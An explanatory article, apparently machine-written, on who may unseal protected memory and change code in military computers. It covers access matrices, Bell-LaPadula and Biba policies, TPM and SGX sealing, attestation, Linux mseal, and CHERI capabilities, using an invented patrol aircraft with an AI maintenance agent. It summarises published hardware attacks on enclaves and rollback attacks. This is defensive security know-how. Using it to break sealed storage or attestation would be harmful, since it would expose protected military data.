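# Who may open sealed memory and change code in military computer systems, including those run by AI

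## What sealed memory and change authority mean

Military computers hold information that an enemy must not see and programs that nobody may alter without permission. Sealed memory is data or code that hardware, encryption or the operating system locks so that it can be opened or changed only under stated conditions. Change authority is the power to decide which people, companies or programs may alter a machine's software, data and settings. A lock protects sealed memory only as well as the rules on who may open it, and somebody can usually change those rules too.

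In an invented example, the mission computer of a patrol aircraft holds an encrypted file of target data and the flight software that uses it. Three requests for changes arrive in the same week. A technician at the base asks to install a correction for a navigation fault. An engineer at the supplier, the company that wrote the software, asks to replace the whole program over a network link. An AI maintenance agent that has read the fault logs asks to rewrite part of the flight software. An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from its weights, which are numbers adjusted by training on large amounts of data. An agent is such a model with tools that let it act on the machine as well as answer questions about it.

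### Four rights

"Access" to this computer covers four separate rights: to read a file, to run a program, to modify either, and to change the rules on who may do these things. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, shows the usual way to record such rights in a matrix. Users and programs are listed down the side, the things they might access along the top, and the permitted kinds of access in the cells. A matrix for the aircraft might look like this.

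| | Target data | Flight software | Access list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight program, while running | read | run | none |
| Technician | none | read, modify | none |
| Supplier's engineer | none | read | none |
| AI maintenance agent | none | read | none |
| Security officer | none | none | read, modify |

Under these entries, the supplier and the agent may study the software and suggest a correction, but only the technician may install it. The flight program must read the target data to work, but the technician who repairs the program has no reason to see that data.

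Permission to run a program is harder to separate from permission to read it than the table implies. A computer runs a program by fetching its instructions, so *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (Biba, 1977) treats running a file as a form of reading it. Landwehr, in a Naval Research Laboratory report on formal models of security, notes that designers seldom used a run-but-not-read permission, perhaps because few systems could enforce one. If a supplier wants the armed forces to be able to run its program but not copy it, an ordinary access list may therefore not be enough.

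The security officer has the most power of anyone in the table, despite having no access to the targets or the software, because whoever can modify the access list can grant any other permission. Biba found this problem in Multics, a time-sharing operating system for which the Air Force was then developing a secure core. Multics kept the access list for each file in the directory above it. Any program that could modify that directory, or any directory further up, could give itself access to the file. The file's own list did not show which programs could do this.

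A party can also gain rights through an intermediary. If the technician's account can take over any right that a maintenance server holds, and the server can modify the access list, then the technician can modify the list too, even though the technician's own cell reads "none". Landwehr reports a proof by Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman that no general method can decide, for every possible set of rules on passing rights along, whether a given party could ever obtain a given right. The question can be answerable for a fixed set of rules, and for one well-studied set a computer can answer it quickly. That method assumes that anyone who can pass on a right eventually will, and critics object that on a real system it would show everyone having access to everything. Landwehr accepts the assumption where users cannot be trusted, as when a military force fears that a technician has been bribed.

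A designer can respond by limiting who holds the fourth right. In the secrecy model that Landwehr describes, a file's creator holds a control attribute that lets the creator grant others access to the file, but the creator cannot pass that attribute on. *Multics Design Document MDD-002* restricts security labels in a similar way. After someone sets a label, only a privileged party can change it, short of deleting the file or otherwise returning the object to the system.

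### What "sealed memory" refers to

"Sealed memory container" is not a standard term, and it seems to join words that engineers use for different things. An Intel developer guide defines an enclave, a region of memory that the processor isolates from other software, as "a container". But *Innovative Technology for CPU Based Attestation and Sealing* (Anati, Gueron and colleagues, 2013) uses "sealing" to mean encrypting data that has to leave the enclave for storage. Someone who asks to open "the sealed memory container" could therefore mean any of three things.

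In one sense, sealed memory is stored data that a machine has encrypted to its own state. For example, Chromium's *SealedStorage*, a software library, can seal data at any time, but the data opens only on the same machine and only when that machine is in a specified state, typically after a verified start-up. The machine recognises its state by using hashes. A hash is a short, fixed-length number that a computer calculates from a file. Any change to the file gives a different number, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file to match the first. Osborn and Challener (2013) explain that start-up software ideally "measures", or hashes, each piece of code before running it. A security chip or firmware called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) stores the results. According to the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body for this technology, a TPM can hold back a key unless the measurements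 show a healthy system. NSA's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Use Cases* (2024) explains that a US Defense Department instruction requires a TPM in devices that come under the department's security configuration guides, when user credentials and stored data need protection. This kind of seal would suit the aircraft's target file, because a thief who removed the disk would have only encrypted data. Once the aircraft starts normally and the file opens, however, the ordinary access rules have to protect it.

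An enclave protects code and data while they are in use. The hardware keeps other software out, including the operating system. When the enclave closes, its contents are lost unless its software has first encrypted a copy and stored it outside.

In Linux, "memory sealing" means locking a region of a running program's memory. Trail of Bits' *A deep dive into Linux's new mseal syscall* (2024) dates the feature to kernel version 6.10 and says it makes memory regions immutable against illicit modification. But Xu's *Introduction of mseal*, part of the kernel's own documentation, explains that the lock fixes the region's attributes, such as whether a program may write to it, and does not make the contents immutable, because a few other ways to write to them remain. The lock also does not hide the contents. Linux has no call to undo it, so it normally lasts until the program ends.

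An order to unseal the aircraft's memory would require very different work depending on how the memory is sealed. For the stored file, someone has to bring the machine into the approved state. For an enclave, the software inside has to release the data, or an authorised version has to decrypt the stored copy. For a Linux memory region, the practical course is to restart the program.

### The check on every access

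Something has to apply the access matrix each time a program reaches for a file. Anderson's panel called it a reference monitor. The Air Force wanted people with different clearances to share one computer, and the panel found that no commercial operating system could withstand a legitimate user who set out to subvert it. Teams of testers had tried to break into such systems, and Anderson records that none of the known attempts had failed. The report also denies that a failed attempt would have proved much, because testers find particular flaws and cannot show that none remain. It asked instead for a mechanism simple enough for people to examine in full, and set three requirements:

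- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It checks every access, with no way round.
- It is small enough for analysts to examine and test completely.

The report applies this list to a real machine, the Honeywell HIS 635, which had a hardware register that confined each user's program to its own area of memory. For tasks such as reading from a disk, though, the program called on the operating system. Most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off, so the register did not check every access. The operating system itself could not qualify as the monitor because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyze completely.

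The requirement that the check apply to every access affects maintenance. Anderson reasons that if the check is off for some program, that program becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the other two requirements itself. On the aircraft, this would apply to a technician's laptop that starts the computer in an unrestricted service mode, and to an AI agent with a standing exemption from the access list. The requirement of complete analysis is hard for an AI model to meet because its behaviour depends on learned numbers.

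The reference monitor is part of the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must function correctly for the security rules to hold. "Trusted" means that security depends on these parts, whether or not they are reliable. Anderson's monitor depends on sound hardware, physical protection of the site and correct identification of every user. Anderson also warns about the tools that build the software, since a compiler, which turns a programmer's text into machine instructions, could insert a hidden way in. Enclaves are meant to shrink the trusted base, though a mistake in an enclave's own software remains as dangerous as before. Anati and colleagues include only the processor's hardware and firmware and the enclave's software in the base for an enclave's secrets, and leave out the operating system.

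Least privilege is the rule for everything outside the base. Each person or program gets only the access its task requires. Biba applies this rule to people and their programs separately. A technician's trustworthiness sets an upper limit on their access, and each program they start should run at the lowest level that lets it do its job. For example, a log viewer does not need permission to rewrite flight software, even when a reliable technician is using it.

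### Keeping secrets and keeping code intact

Military computer security began with secrecy. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) set out its best-known rules. Every file has a classification, and every program runs at a security level. In Landwehr's account, a program may read a file only if the program's level is at least as high as the file's, and may add to a file only if the file's level is at least as high as the program's. These rules, known as "no read up, no write down", keep information from flowing to a lower level.

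Biba's strict integrity policy turns both rules over. Each file and program also gets an integrity level, which reflects the damage that sabotage could do. Writing *L* for the secrecy level and *I* for the integrity level, the conditions are:

| | Bell-LaPadula (secrecy) | Biba (integrity) |
|---|---|---|
| To read | *L*(program) ≥ *L*(file) | *I*(file) ≥ *I*(program) |
| To write | *L*(file) ≥ *L*(program) | *I*(program) ≥ *I*(file) |

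Suppose the flight software is Secret and high-integrity, while the AI maintenance agent is Unclassified and low-integrity. The agent asks to append instructions to the flight software. The secrecy rules forbid the agent to read the software but permit the addition, because adding Unclassified material to a Secret file reveals no secrets. The integrity rules do the opposite, allowing the agent to read the software but not change it. A computer that enforced only the secrecy rules could therefore keep every target confidential and still let the low-integrity agent change the flight software.

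Biba gives the example of a routine that calculates routes for a military logistics program. All users should be able to run it, and nobody should be able to modify it. No single secrecy level can express both rules, so raising or lowering the label does not help. Biba adds that malicious modification of crucial information sometimes matters more than its disclosure.

Under strict integrity, a program may not read anything of lower integrity than itself. This puts a great deal of material out of reach of a high-integrity program, and on the aircraft that could include the fault logs a repair depends on. Biba considers two looser policies. Under the low-water mark policy, a program may read anything, but its level drops to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read. A repair tool that opened an unverified log would therefore lose the power to modify flight software until someone restarted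 it. The ring policy lets a program read anything and keep its level, which is the most convenient arrangement but gives the weakest assurance, since each program is left to check its own inputs.

All of these integrity policies assume that the software behaved properly when it arrived, and they prevent less trusted parties from corrupting it later. A program that is faulty or malicious from the beginning keeps its high integrity label. Biba leaves that danger to program verification, which means proving that the code meets its specification.

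### Who might make the wrong change

The familiar opponent is an outsider who steals the machine or breaks in over a network. In 1972 the defence was to surround a group of users who all held the same clearance with guards, procedures and protected communications. Anderson observes that uniform clearance removed the insider threat only by definition. An insider already has legitimate access, like the technician in the aircraft case. The matrix allows the technician to modify flight software, so the access list will not stop a malicious correction. Forces therefore add a second person, a practice called separation of duties. A careless maintainer has the same rights and can do harm by accident, for instance by loading the wrong version. Anderson found that the controls in commercial systems of the time were meant to contain such errors, because their designers had not expected deliberate attacks.

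The supplier is harder to classify because the force depends on it. Anderson's report argues that when the manufacturer maintains and improves the software, the customer cannot guarantee that nobody has inserted a "trap door", a concealed means of suspending the security controls. It proposed gathering the security functions into one or a few modules and having fully cleared people write them in a secure environment. Modern systems also rely on digital signatures. The holder of a private key uses it to calculate a signature over a file, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that this key produced the signature and that the file has not changed since. A hash identifies the software, and a signature also shows which key-holder vouched for it. Neither would reveal a trap door that the supplier inserted before signing.

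The last party on the list is a program that someone else has taken control of or that hides a harmful function. Biba describes the second kind as a Trojan horse, a useful routine that one party supplies and another runs with greater access rights than the supplier has. Under the access list, both the program and the change it makes are authorised. On the aircraft, the technician's diagnostic tool could make a harmful change this way, and so could the AI agent if someone gave it permission to modify the software.

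## How sealed data is tied to a machine's state and opened again

The target file on the patrol aircraft should open after a normal start-up and stay closed if someone has altered the software. The computer's TPM enforces this by releasing the decryption key only if the start-up measurements match approved ones, which someone has to choose in advance. Legitimate updates and repairs to the software also change the measurements, so the file will stay closed after them too unless someone with the authority to do so approves the new state.

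### Measuring the start-up

A computer starts in stages. Built-in firmware loads a small program called the boot loader, which loads the kernel, the core of the operating system. Each stage measures the next before handing over control, and the TPM collects the results in Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs). Version 2.0 of the TPM specification defines 24 PCRs, according to *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026). The NSA explains that each register covers one area, such as the firmware's code or its settings.

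Software cannot write a value of its own choice into a register. Short of a reset, it can only "extend" the register, an operation that Nyman, Ekberg and Asokan (2014), in *Citizen Electronic Identities using TPM 2.0*, define as follows:

```
PCR_new = H(PCR_old || measurement)
```

If a register begins at zero and the computer loads firmware F, boot loader B and kernel K, the register ends at H(H(H(0 || F) || B) || K), where H is the hash function and || joins two values end to end. If an intruder replaces the boot loader, the firmware measures the replacement before running it, so the replacement cannot keep its own hash out of the register. The replacement can add measurements afterwards, but it would have to break the hash function to find one that returned the register to its normal value. Loading the same programs in a different order also gives a different value.

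Nothing measures the code that takes the first measurement. If that code sends the TPM the hash of genuine firmware but loads something else, none of the later measurements can be trusted. That code is therefore part of the trusted computing base.

NSA describes the TPM as an observer with no active enforcement role. An altered boot loader will still run, but the TPM will then keep the secret sealed. A separate mechanism, secure boot, blocks unapproved code at start-up.

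### Writing conditions for release

In version 1.2 of the TPM, an owner could protect a key with a password, register values, or both. Version 2.0 lets the owner combine many kinds of conditions into a policy. The chip stores only a single hash of the policy alongside the secret.

To open the secret, software starts a session with the TPM. The session has its own running hash, the policy digest, which begins at zero. The software then sends a series of policy commands, each of which asserts a condition. As each assertion succeeds, the chip updates the digest:

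```
digest_new = H(digest_old || command || arguments)
```

After the last command, the chip compares the session's digest with the stored hash and releases the secret if they match. They match only if the software has gone through the same conditions in the same order.

The main command for the target file is PolicyPCR, which takes a choice of registers and a hash of their expected values. A program might pass this check and then load something harmful before using the secret. Nyman and colleagues explain that the TPM prevents this by counting every change to its registers. The session records the count at the time of the check, and authorization fails if the count has since changed.

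Conditions in sequence work as a logical AND. Suppose the force wants both the security officer and the technician to sign before a maintenance key opens. The TPM has a command that accepts a signature from a named key and adds that key's name to the digest. Leaving out some detail, the two steps are:

```
d1 = H(0  || signed || officer's key)
d2 = H(d1 || signed || technician's key)
```

The chip stores the secret with d2, the digest that the session reaches after the officer's signature and then the technician's. The officer's signature alone takes the session to d1, which does not match. If the technician's signature comes first, the session ends at a different digest and the secret stays sealed, even though both people have signed. The software then has to start again in the right order.

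For alternatives there is a command called PolicyOR. The force may want the key to open either after a normal start-up, which gives digest *a*, or after the two signatures, which give d2. PolicyOR takes the list of acceptable digests. If the session's current digest is on the list, the chip replaces it with a hash of the whole list:

```
digest_new = H(0 || PolicyOR || a || d2)
```

Both routes now produce the same value, which the owner stores with the secret. An intruder whose session has reached some other digest could submit a list that includes it, but that list would have a different hash, which would not match the stored value. A list holds up to eight digests, and designers can nest lists to allow more. An intruder needs to satisfy only one branch, so the policy is only as secure as the branch that is easiest to satisfy.

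### Approving a new state

Suppose the supplier now corrects the aircraft's firmware. The new code has a new hash, so the register ends at a new value and the target file stays sealed even though the machine is healthy. Nyman and colleagues call such policies "brittle". An owner cannot edit a stored key's policy after creating the key. The owner could open the secret before the update and reseal it to the values expected afterwards, but would need to know those values. In 2024 the NSA found that few vendors published the hashes customers would need.

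The command PolicyAuthorize deals with this by letting the holder of a chosen key approve new policies later. Call the holder A. After the update, the software runs PolicyPCR with the new register values and then presents A's signature over the resulting digest. If the signature is valid, the chip replaces the digest:

```
digest_new = H(0 || PolicyAuthorize || name of A's key)
```

The digest depends on A's key and not on the register values. The old firmware with its old signature and the new firmware with its new one therefore produce the same digest, and either can open the secret. Because the old signature still works, someone who reinstalls the old firmware, with the fault that the update corrected, can still open the secret unless the policy adds another condition, such as a minimum version number held in the TPM.

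In Nyman and colleagues' example, A is the computer's manufacturer. On the aircraft, a supplier in that position could approve any start-up state, including one that nobody in the armed forces had examined. If the force keeps the key, the supplier has to submit each update to the force, which needs people who can assess it before signing.

### Sealing inside an enclave

Intel's enclave technology, Software Guard Extensions (SGX), ties sealed data to an enclave's identity through the encryption key, without comparing policies. Intel places a secret in each processor during manufacture. When an enclave requests a sealing key, the processor calculates one from this secret and the enclave's identity. An enclave with the wrong identity receives a different key, which will not decrypt the data.

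*TEE-based Key-Value Stores* (Ait Messaoud, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne, 2025) describes two kinds of identity that the key can depend on. MRENCLAVE is a hash of the enclave's code and fixed data when it is created. MRSIGNER is a hash that identifies whoever signed the enclave, typically the software's supplier. The choice matters most during an update. Suppose the mission computer handles target data in an enclave, and the supplier issues version 5 to correct a fault in version 4.

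If version 4 sealed the file under MRENCLAVE, version 5 cannot open it. The new code has a different hash, so the processor gives it a different key, just as it would for a tampered copy. Someone has to run version 4 again to open the file, verify version 5's identity and pass it the contents. If the supplier did not build that function into version 4, the base has to reload the target data from another copy.

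If version 4 sealed the file under MRSIGNER, version 5 can open it immediately because the same supplier signed both. Intel's design limits this access with two numbers that the signer assigns. The product number has to match, so the supplier's unrelated programs cannot get the key. An enclave can obtain keys for its own security version number and lower ones, but not higher ones. Version 5 can therefore read version 4's files, but an intruder who reinstalls version 4 cannot read files that version 5 sealed.

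These numbers do not protect against misuse by the signer. The supplier, or anyone who has stolen its signing key, could sign an enclave with the right product number, a high version number and a function that copies the targets out. That enclave would receive the sealing key, but only if it ran on the aircraft's own processor.

Designers sometimes want enclaves to share a key in this way. Sasaki and colleagues built PRA-TLS, a system in which one enclave serves an application and another serves a program that monitors the application. The two enclaves derive the same key because they run on the same machine and have the same signer. They use the key to confirm that the monitoring evidence came from that machine.

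The TPM and SGX methods end in the same choice:

| What the seal depends on | After a legitimate update | Who can let new code open the data |
|---|---|---|
| TPM: fixed register values | Stays closed | Nobody, unless someone seals the data again |
| TPM: PolicyAuthorize | Opens when the key-holder signs the new values | Holder of the approving key |
| SGX: exact code (MRENCLAVE) | Stays closed to the new version | Nobody, unless the old version hands the data over |
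| SGX: signer (MRSIGNER) | Opens | Holder of the signing key |

Flexible sealing gives control of the sealed data to whoever holds the signing key. The aircraft's access list doesn't allow the supplier's engineer to read the target data, but under MRSIGNER the supplier can write and sign a program that reads it. A force that wants flexible sealing without this risk has to hold the signing key itself.

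### Old data served as new

Sealing hides data and reveals tampering, but it does not show how old the data is. Wilde, Gruel and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Forking Way* that an enclave reaches the disk only through the operating system, which may be hostile. The enclave cannot tell whether a sealed file supplied by the operating system is the latest version.

They describe the attack, known as a rollback, with an enclave that saves its state after every input. The enclave starts in state s0, receives input i1 and saves the new state s1. The attacker then shuts it down, restarts it and supplies the file for s0, without decrypting or altering anything. When the enclave receives i2, it calculates its next state from s0, as though i1 had never arrived. If i1 was an order removing a hospital from the aircraft's target file, the hospital is back in that file.

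An attacker can get a similar result by running two copies of the enclave and sending i1 to one and i2 to the other. SGX cannot distinguish two copies of the same program on one processor, and it gives both the same sealing key. Wilde and colleagues examined 29 designs that combine enclaves with blockchains (shared ledgers kept by many computers). They found previously unreported copying attacks on three production-ready systems. Two of those attacks worked despite defences against rollback.

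The usual defence is a monotonic counter, a number in hardware that can only go up. The program increases the counter when it saves a file and writes the new number inside the sealed data. An older file contains a lower number, so the program rejects it. A TPM can apply a similar check with a policy command that compares a value with a number in the chip's own storage.

Counters are slow and wear out. Gregor, Ozga and colleagues (2020) report in *Trust Management as a Service* that SGX counters could be increased at most 20 times a second. An application that waited for each increase would be limited to about 13 protected updates a second. They were building PALÆMON, a service that stores keys and supplies them to approved programs. One of its first users was a machine-learning company that wanted to limit how many AI models a customer could train with its software. The customer could have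 evaded the limit by restoring the software's files to an earlier state.

PALÆMON uses the hardware counter only when it starts and stops. At start-up, the service checks that the version number in its database, *v*, equals the hardware counter, *c*. It then increases *c*, so *v* is lower than *c* while the service runs. An orderly shutdown raises *v* to match. If an attacker restores an old database, *v* is too low and the service exits. If someone starts a second copy while the first is running, the numbers also differ and the second copy exits.

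A crash also leaves the numbers unequal, so PALÆMON will not restart after one. Gregor and colleagues treat a crash as an attack because they assume that the service runs on well-maintained machines with backup power and that another copy can take over. An aircraft computer that loses power in flight may have no other copy to take over, and the same rule would lock the crew out of their data. Someone would then need the authority to accept the older file, and that person could also approve a rollback.

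### Proving a machine's state to a distant key-holder

The methods described so far leave the means of opening the data on the machine. The force could instead keep the decryption key at the base and send it only after the aircraft's computer has shown what software it is running, a step called attestation.

TPM attestation uses two keys inside the chip. The endorsement key identifies the chip as genuine, usually with a certificate from its manufacturer. The attestation key signs a "quote", a statement of selected register values. A computer called the verifier checks the signature and compares the values with approved ones. The party relying on the result then decides whether to trust the machine. In SGX, an enclave supplied by Intel signs a quote containing the hash of the application's enclave.

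Intel's earlier scheme sent quotes to its own online service for checking. Ait Messaoud and colleagues explain that Intel is replacing it with DCAP, in which a data centre stores the necessary certificates and runs the checks itself. That would suit a closed military network, although the certificates still come from Intel.

PALÆMON is a service that releases secrets, such as keys, to an application after attestation. For each application, the owners write a policy that lists the permitted code hashes and processors and the secrets to supply. The application starts in an enclave and creates a key pair for the connection. It obtains a quote that links its public key to its code hash, and sends the quote to PALÆMON. The service checks that the policy permits the hash and the processor and that the public key belongs to the program at the other end of the connection, then sends the secrets.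 In tests by Gregor and colleagues, this took about 15 milliseconds, compared with 280 or more when Intel's online service did the checking.

An update to the aircraft's enclave would work differently here. Version 5 has a new hash, so even with the supplier's signature it receives nothing until the owners add that hash to the policy. They can delete version 4's hash at the same time, which ends the faulty version's access to the key.

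Changing the policy requires approval from a board. If the owners think that up to *f* members might be careless or dishonest, they require at least *f* + 1 approvals, so that at least one comes from a reliable member. They can also give particular members a veto. A board member may be a person, an organisation or a program that analyses the source code. Unlike in secret sharing, where people each hold part of the key, the board members share only the decision to release it.

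Attestation by an SGX quote covers the enclave's code and initial state but not the ordinary program that calls it. Sasaki and colleagues warn that a malicious program can call a genuine enclave with false inputs, or call its functions in the wrong order, and the quote will still be valid. They also cite experiments by Ruffin and colleagues on Keylime, an open-source attestation tool that monitors running machines. Unexpected operating-system updates caused false alarms, and five weaknesses allowed attackers to escape detection.

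The NSA wrote in 2024 that no finished product combined continuous monitoring of TPM measurements with data on which measurements to trust. A remote key service needs a working connection, so if an aircraft loses contact before it receives its key, its crew cannot open the file, even if the computer is in the approved state.

### Attacks on the hardware

Sealing depends on chips keeping their own keys secret. Disk encryption with a TPM is vulnerable when the chip releases a key. Microsoft's BitLocker, for example, encrypts a Windows disk with a key that the TPM releases once the machine's measurements match. If the TPM is a separate chip, the key travels to the processor over wires on the main board. NSA warned in 2024 that probes on those wires could capture the key. The warning does not cover TPMs built into a processor. Until encrypted connections between the chip and the processor become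 widely available, the agency advises users to require a PIN as well.

Enclaves have had more serious security problems. "Trusted execution environment", or TEE, is the general name for hardware that isolates programs this way. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are TEEs that protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The processor encrypts the data it sends to the memory modules, but on current servers, identical data at the same address encrypts to the same result until the key changes. *TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies this as a major cause of two of the attacks below, Battering RAM and TEE.fail.

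Earlier SGX processors for personal computers protected memory more strongly by varying the encryption with every write and keeping a tree of checksums that revealed tampering. That design limited secure memory to 128 megabytes. Ait Messaoud and colleagues report that Intel's server version, released in 2021, raised the limit to 512 gigabytes and dropped the checksum tree.

The BadRAM attack, published in December 2024, made a memory module report a false size, so that two addresses led to the same place in memory and an attacker could reach protected data through the second. AMD responded with firmware that checks for duplicate addresses at start-up. Battering RAM, which researchers at KU Leuven and Birmingham published in 2025, creates the duplicates with an interposer, a small circuit board between a memory module and its slot. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an inexpensive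 interposer that evaded the start-up check.

WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only records the encrypted traffic. Because the encryption repeats itself, the researchers could work out secrets from the patterns. They extracted an SGX attestation key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. TEE.fail extended this work from DDR4 memory to the newer DDR5, which the latest Intel and AMD servers use. Earlier researchers had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) say in *Poster*, a summary of TEE.fail, that hobbyists could build it from second-hand parts for less than $1,000.

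| Attack | Access needed | Equipment cost | What it exposed | Maker's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | Usually physical, to a memory module | About $10 | Memory and attestation of AMD SEV-SNP machines | AMD: firmware update |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Physical, to install an interposer | About $50 | Protected data on Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 | Intel: physical attack, out of scope |
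| WireTap (2025) | Physical, to install an interposer | Under $1,000 | SGX attestation key on DDR4 servers | Intel: physical attack, out of scope |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical, plus control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys and signing keys in an AMD virtual machine, on DDR5 servers | Intel: out of scope. AMD: out of scope, no fix planned |

Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, gives a price range of $50 to $1,000 for the Battering RAM and WireTap interposers together. Intel replied to TEE.fail in *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD replied in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel says no update can change how existing processors encrypt memory. When the researchers announced TEE.fail in October 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used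 it outside the laboratory.

Losing an attestation key does more damage than losing one file, because anyone who has the key can sign false quotes on an ordinary computer. Chuang and colleagues extracted keys from machines that Intel's system rated as fully up to date, so a verifier would have accepted the forged quotes. The researchers also passed Nvidia's attestation for graphics processors, which run many AI models, while running the work without TEE protection. A key service like PALÆMON would send its secrets to an unprotected machine if the forged quote named an approved program and processor.

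Guards around a server do not stop every attack of this type. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes a software-only method for extracting the secret seed used to derive the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors. The method combines a flaw in how the processor's security firmware is decrypted with a weakness in the controls on the chip's permanent storage.

### Equipment that the enemy may capture

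Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from their security claims because they expect the owner to guard the machine. Most of the attacks in the table need someone to install an interposer, and *TEE Anchor* notes that this is harder in a well-guarded data centre. An enemy who captures an aircraft, vehicle or drone has the machine itself and plenty of time to work on it. *SoK* (Schneider, Masti and colleagues, 2022), a survey of enclave designs, found none that defends against an attacker who takes the chip apart or disturbs its power supply to cause errors. A force should therefore assume that a capable enemy will eventually open any sealed data that a captured machine can open by itself.

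An enemy who captures a machine can sometimes unlock its disk just by switching it on. If the TPM releases the disk key after any normal start-up, it will do so for the enemy too, because the software is unchanged and the measurements match. Only the ordinary access rules then protect the data. Requiring a PIN helps because it is not stored in readable form on the machine, though the enemy may also have captured someone who knows it.

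If the key is kept at the base, the force can remove the captured computer from the list of permitted processors, and the key service will then send it no more keys. Chuang and colleagues report that several commercial systems are adding checks on a machine's location, or lists of individual processors known to be in secure places. A location check designed for data centres would not suit an aircraft, but a list of individual processors could. The list works only if the force learns of the capture in time, and it cannot recover keys that the machine has already received.

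The damage also depends on how many machines share a key. The Secret Network, a blockchain that runs on SGX, gave the same master key to every computer that validates its transactions. Chuang and colleagues attacked one of these computers and obtained the key for the whole network. A force that used one key for every aircraft in a fleet would risk exposing that key each time it lost one.

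## How running programs are kept from being rewritten

Sealing protects the patrol aircraft's target file until the mission computer opens it. From then on, the file is only as safe as the program that reads it. An attacker can change that program on the disk before it starts or in memory while it runs. Signature checks at start-up protect the copy on disk, and the processor's memory hardware protects the copy in memory.

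### From power-on to a running program

When a computer starts, its processor runs a small program that the processor's maker placed in read-only memory. With secure boot, this program uses a built-in public key to check the signature on the boot loader, and runs the boot loader only if the signature is valid. The boot loader checks the kernel in the same way, and the kernel can then check drivers and applications. Unlike a TPM, secure boot therefore stops altered code from running.

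Whoever controls the built-in key decides what the machine will run. On many embedded computers the manufacturer fixes the key permanently in the chip. On an ordinary PC the keys are stored in the firmware settings, and the owner can usually replace them.

The damage from a missing check depends on where in the chain it is missing. If the boot loader does not check the kernel, anyone who can write to the disk can install their own kernel, which then controls the memory of every program. If the kernel is genuine but does not check applications, an attacker can replace the flight program but gets only that program's rights. Some car computers have accepted new software too readily. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes experiments in which Kohno and Savage plugged into a car's diagnostic port and replaced the software on every computer in the car. A virus on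 a repair shop's diagnostic computer could do the same when a mechanic connected it to the car.

Once the kernel has loaded the flight program, the memory management unit, a part of the processor, enforces limits on its memory. It handles memory in pages, commonly of 4,096 bytes, and the kernel marks what the program may do with each one. A typical program has these markings:

| Contents of the page | Read | Write | Execute |
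|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | yes | no | yes |
| Constants, such as fixed tables | yes | no | no |
| Working data, including incoming messages | yes | yes | no |

If an instruction breaks these limits, the processor raises an exception, which normally ends the program.

No page in the table is both writable and executable. Suppose a flaw in the flight program makes it copy a radio message into a space too small for it. The extra bytes overwrite neighbouring data, including the address at which the program will continue after the copy. An attacker can put machine instructions in the message and change that address to point to them. If the page holding the message were executable, the processor would run those instructions with all the flight program's rights. Because the page is writable, it is not executable, and the program stops instead. Losing the flight program in the air is serious,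 but the attacker has not gained control of it. If the pages holding the program's own instructions were writable, the attacker could overwrite the program directly.

Some programs, such as web browsers, generate instructions as they run, so they need memory pages that can change from writable to executable. The US Air Force bans self-modifying code in nuclear software.

### Locks that the program cannot undo

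A program can call the kernel to change the markings on its own pages. On Linux, this call is named mprotect. An attacker who cannot run new instructions may still corrupt an address that the program passes to this call, so that the kernel makes an instruction page writable. The kernel would normally allow the change, because the request comes from the program that owns the memory.

The Linux call mseal removes this option. The loader, which places a program in memory, can mark the instruction pages and then seal them:

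```
mseal(code, 4096)
mprotect(code, 4096, read + write)    refused
munmap(code, 4096)                    refused
```

Xu explains that the kernel blocks the munmap call, which would remove the page, because an attacker could then put a different page in the empty space. The kernel also blocks certain calls that discard a page's contents, because code without write permission could use them to reset the page to zeros.

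The remaining ways to write to a sealed page include Linux's debugging interface and a special file that gives a program access to its own memory. Xu leaves these to other security measures. On the aircraft, the force could deny debugging rights to ordinary accounts. The seal also depends on the kernel, so an attacker who controls the kernel can change the markings directly.

Permanent locks can interfere with legitimate software. If a program seals memory that it later needs to release, that memory is wasted until the program ends. Linux can also seal the regions that the kernel itself adds to each program, but Xu warns that this breaks several tools, including one that saves a running program and restores it later.

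Memory protection keys suit data that a program must change occasionally. On Intel processors that support them, the kernel assigns each page one of 16 key numbers. A processor register records whether the running code may read or write the pages under each key. The flight program could put its route table under key 3 and allow writing only while it accepts a new route. A faulty write to the table at any other time would cause an exception.

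The program can change that register with a single instruction, without calling the kernel. This makes the keys fast, but an attacker who can steer the program to that instruction can make the page writable again. Sealing the page with mseal blocks the call that would assign it another key, but does not stop this attack.

### Pointers that carry their own limits

Page markings apply to a whole program, so a flaw in its radio code can damage any of its writable data. A bad pointer usually causes the damage. A pointer is a number that gives a location in memory, and on an ordinary processor a program can calculate any number and try to use it as a pointer.

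CHERI, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and SRI International, replaces these numbers with capabilities. A capability contains an address, the bounds of the memory it covers and the permitted kinds of access. The processor checks all three each time a program uses the capability. A program can narrow a capability's bounds but cannot widen them, and tampering makes the capability invalid. In the radio example, the capability for the message space would cover only that space. The processor would stop the copy at the first extra byte, before it reached the return address.

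CHERIoT (2025), which adapts CHERI to small embedded computers, explains that capabilities can also be sealed. For example, the navigation software might give the AI maintenance agent a reference to a route record. The agent must return the reference when it requests a check of that route, but must not read or change the record.

```
p = { address 0x8000, length 64, read + write, type 0 }
k = { address 5, may seal and unseal }

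s = seal(p, k)        s is a copy of p with type 5
read through s        exception
s + 8                 invalid capability
unseal(s, k)          returns p
```

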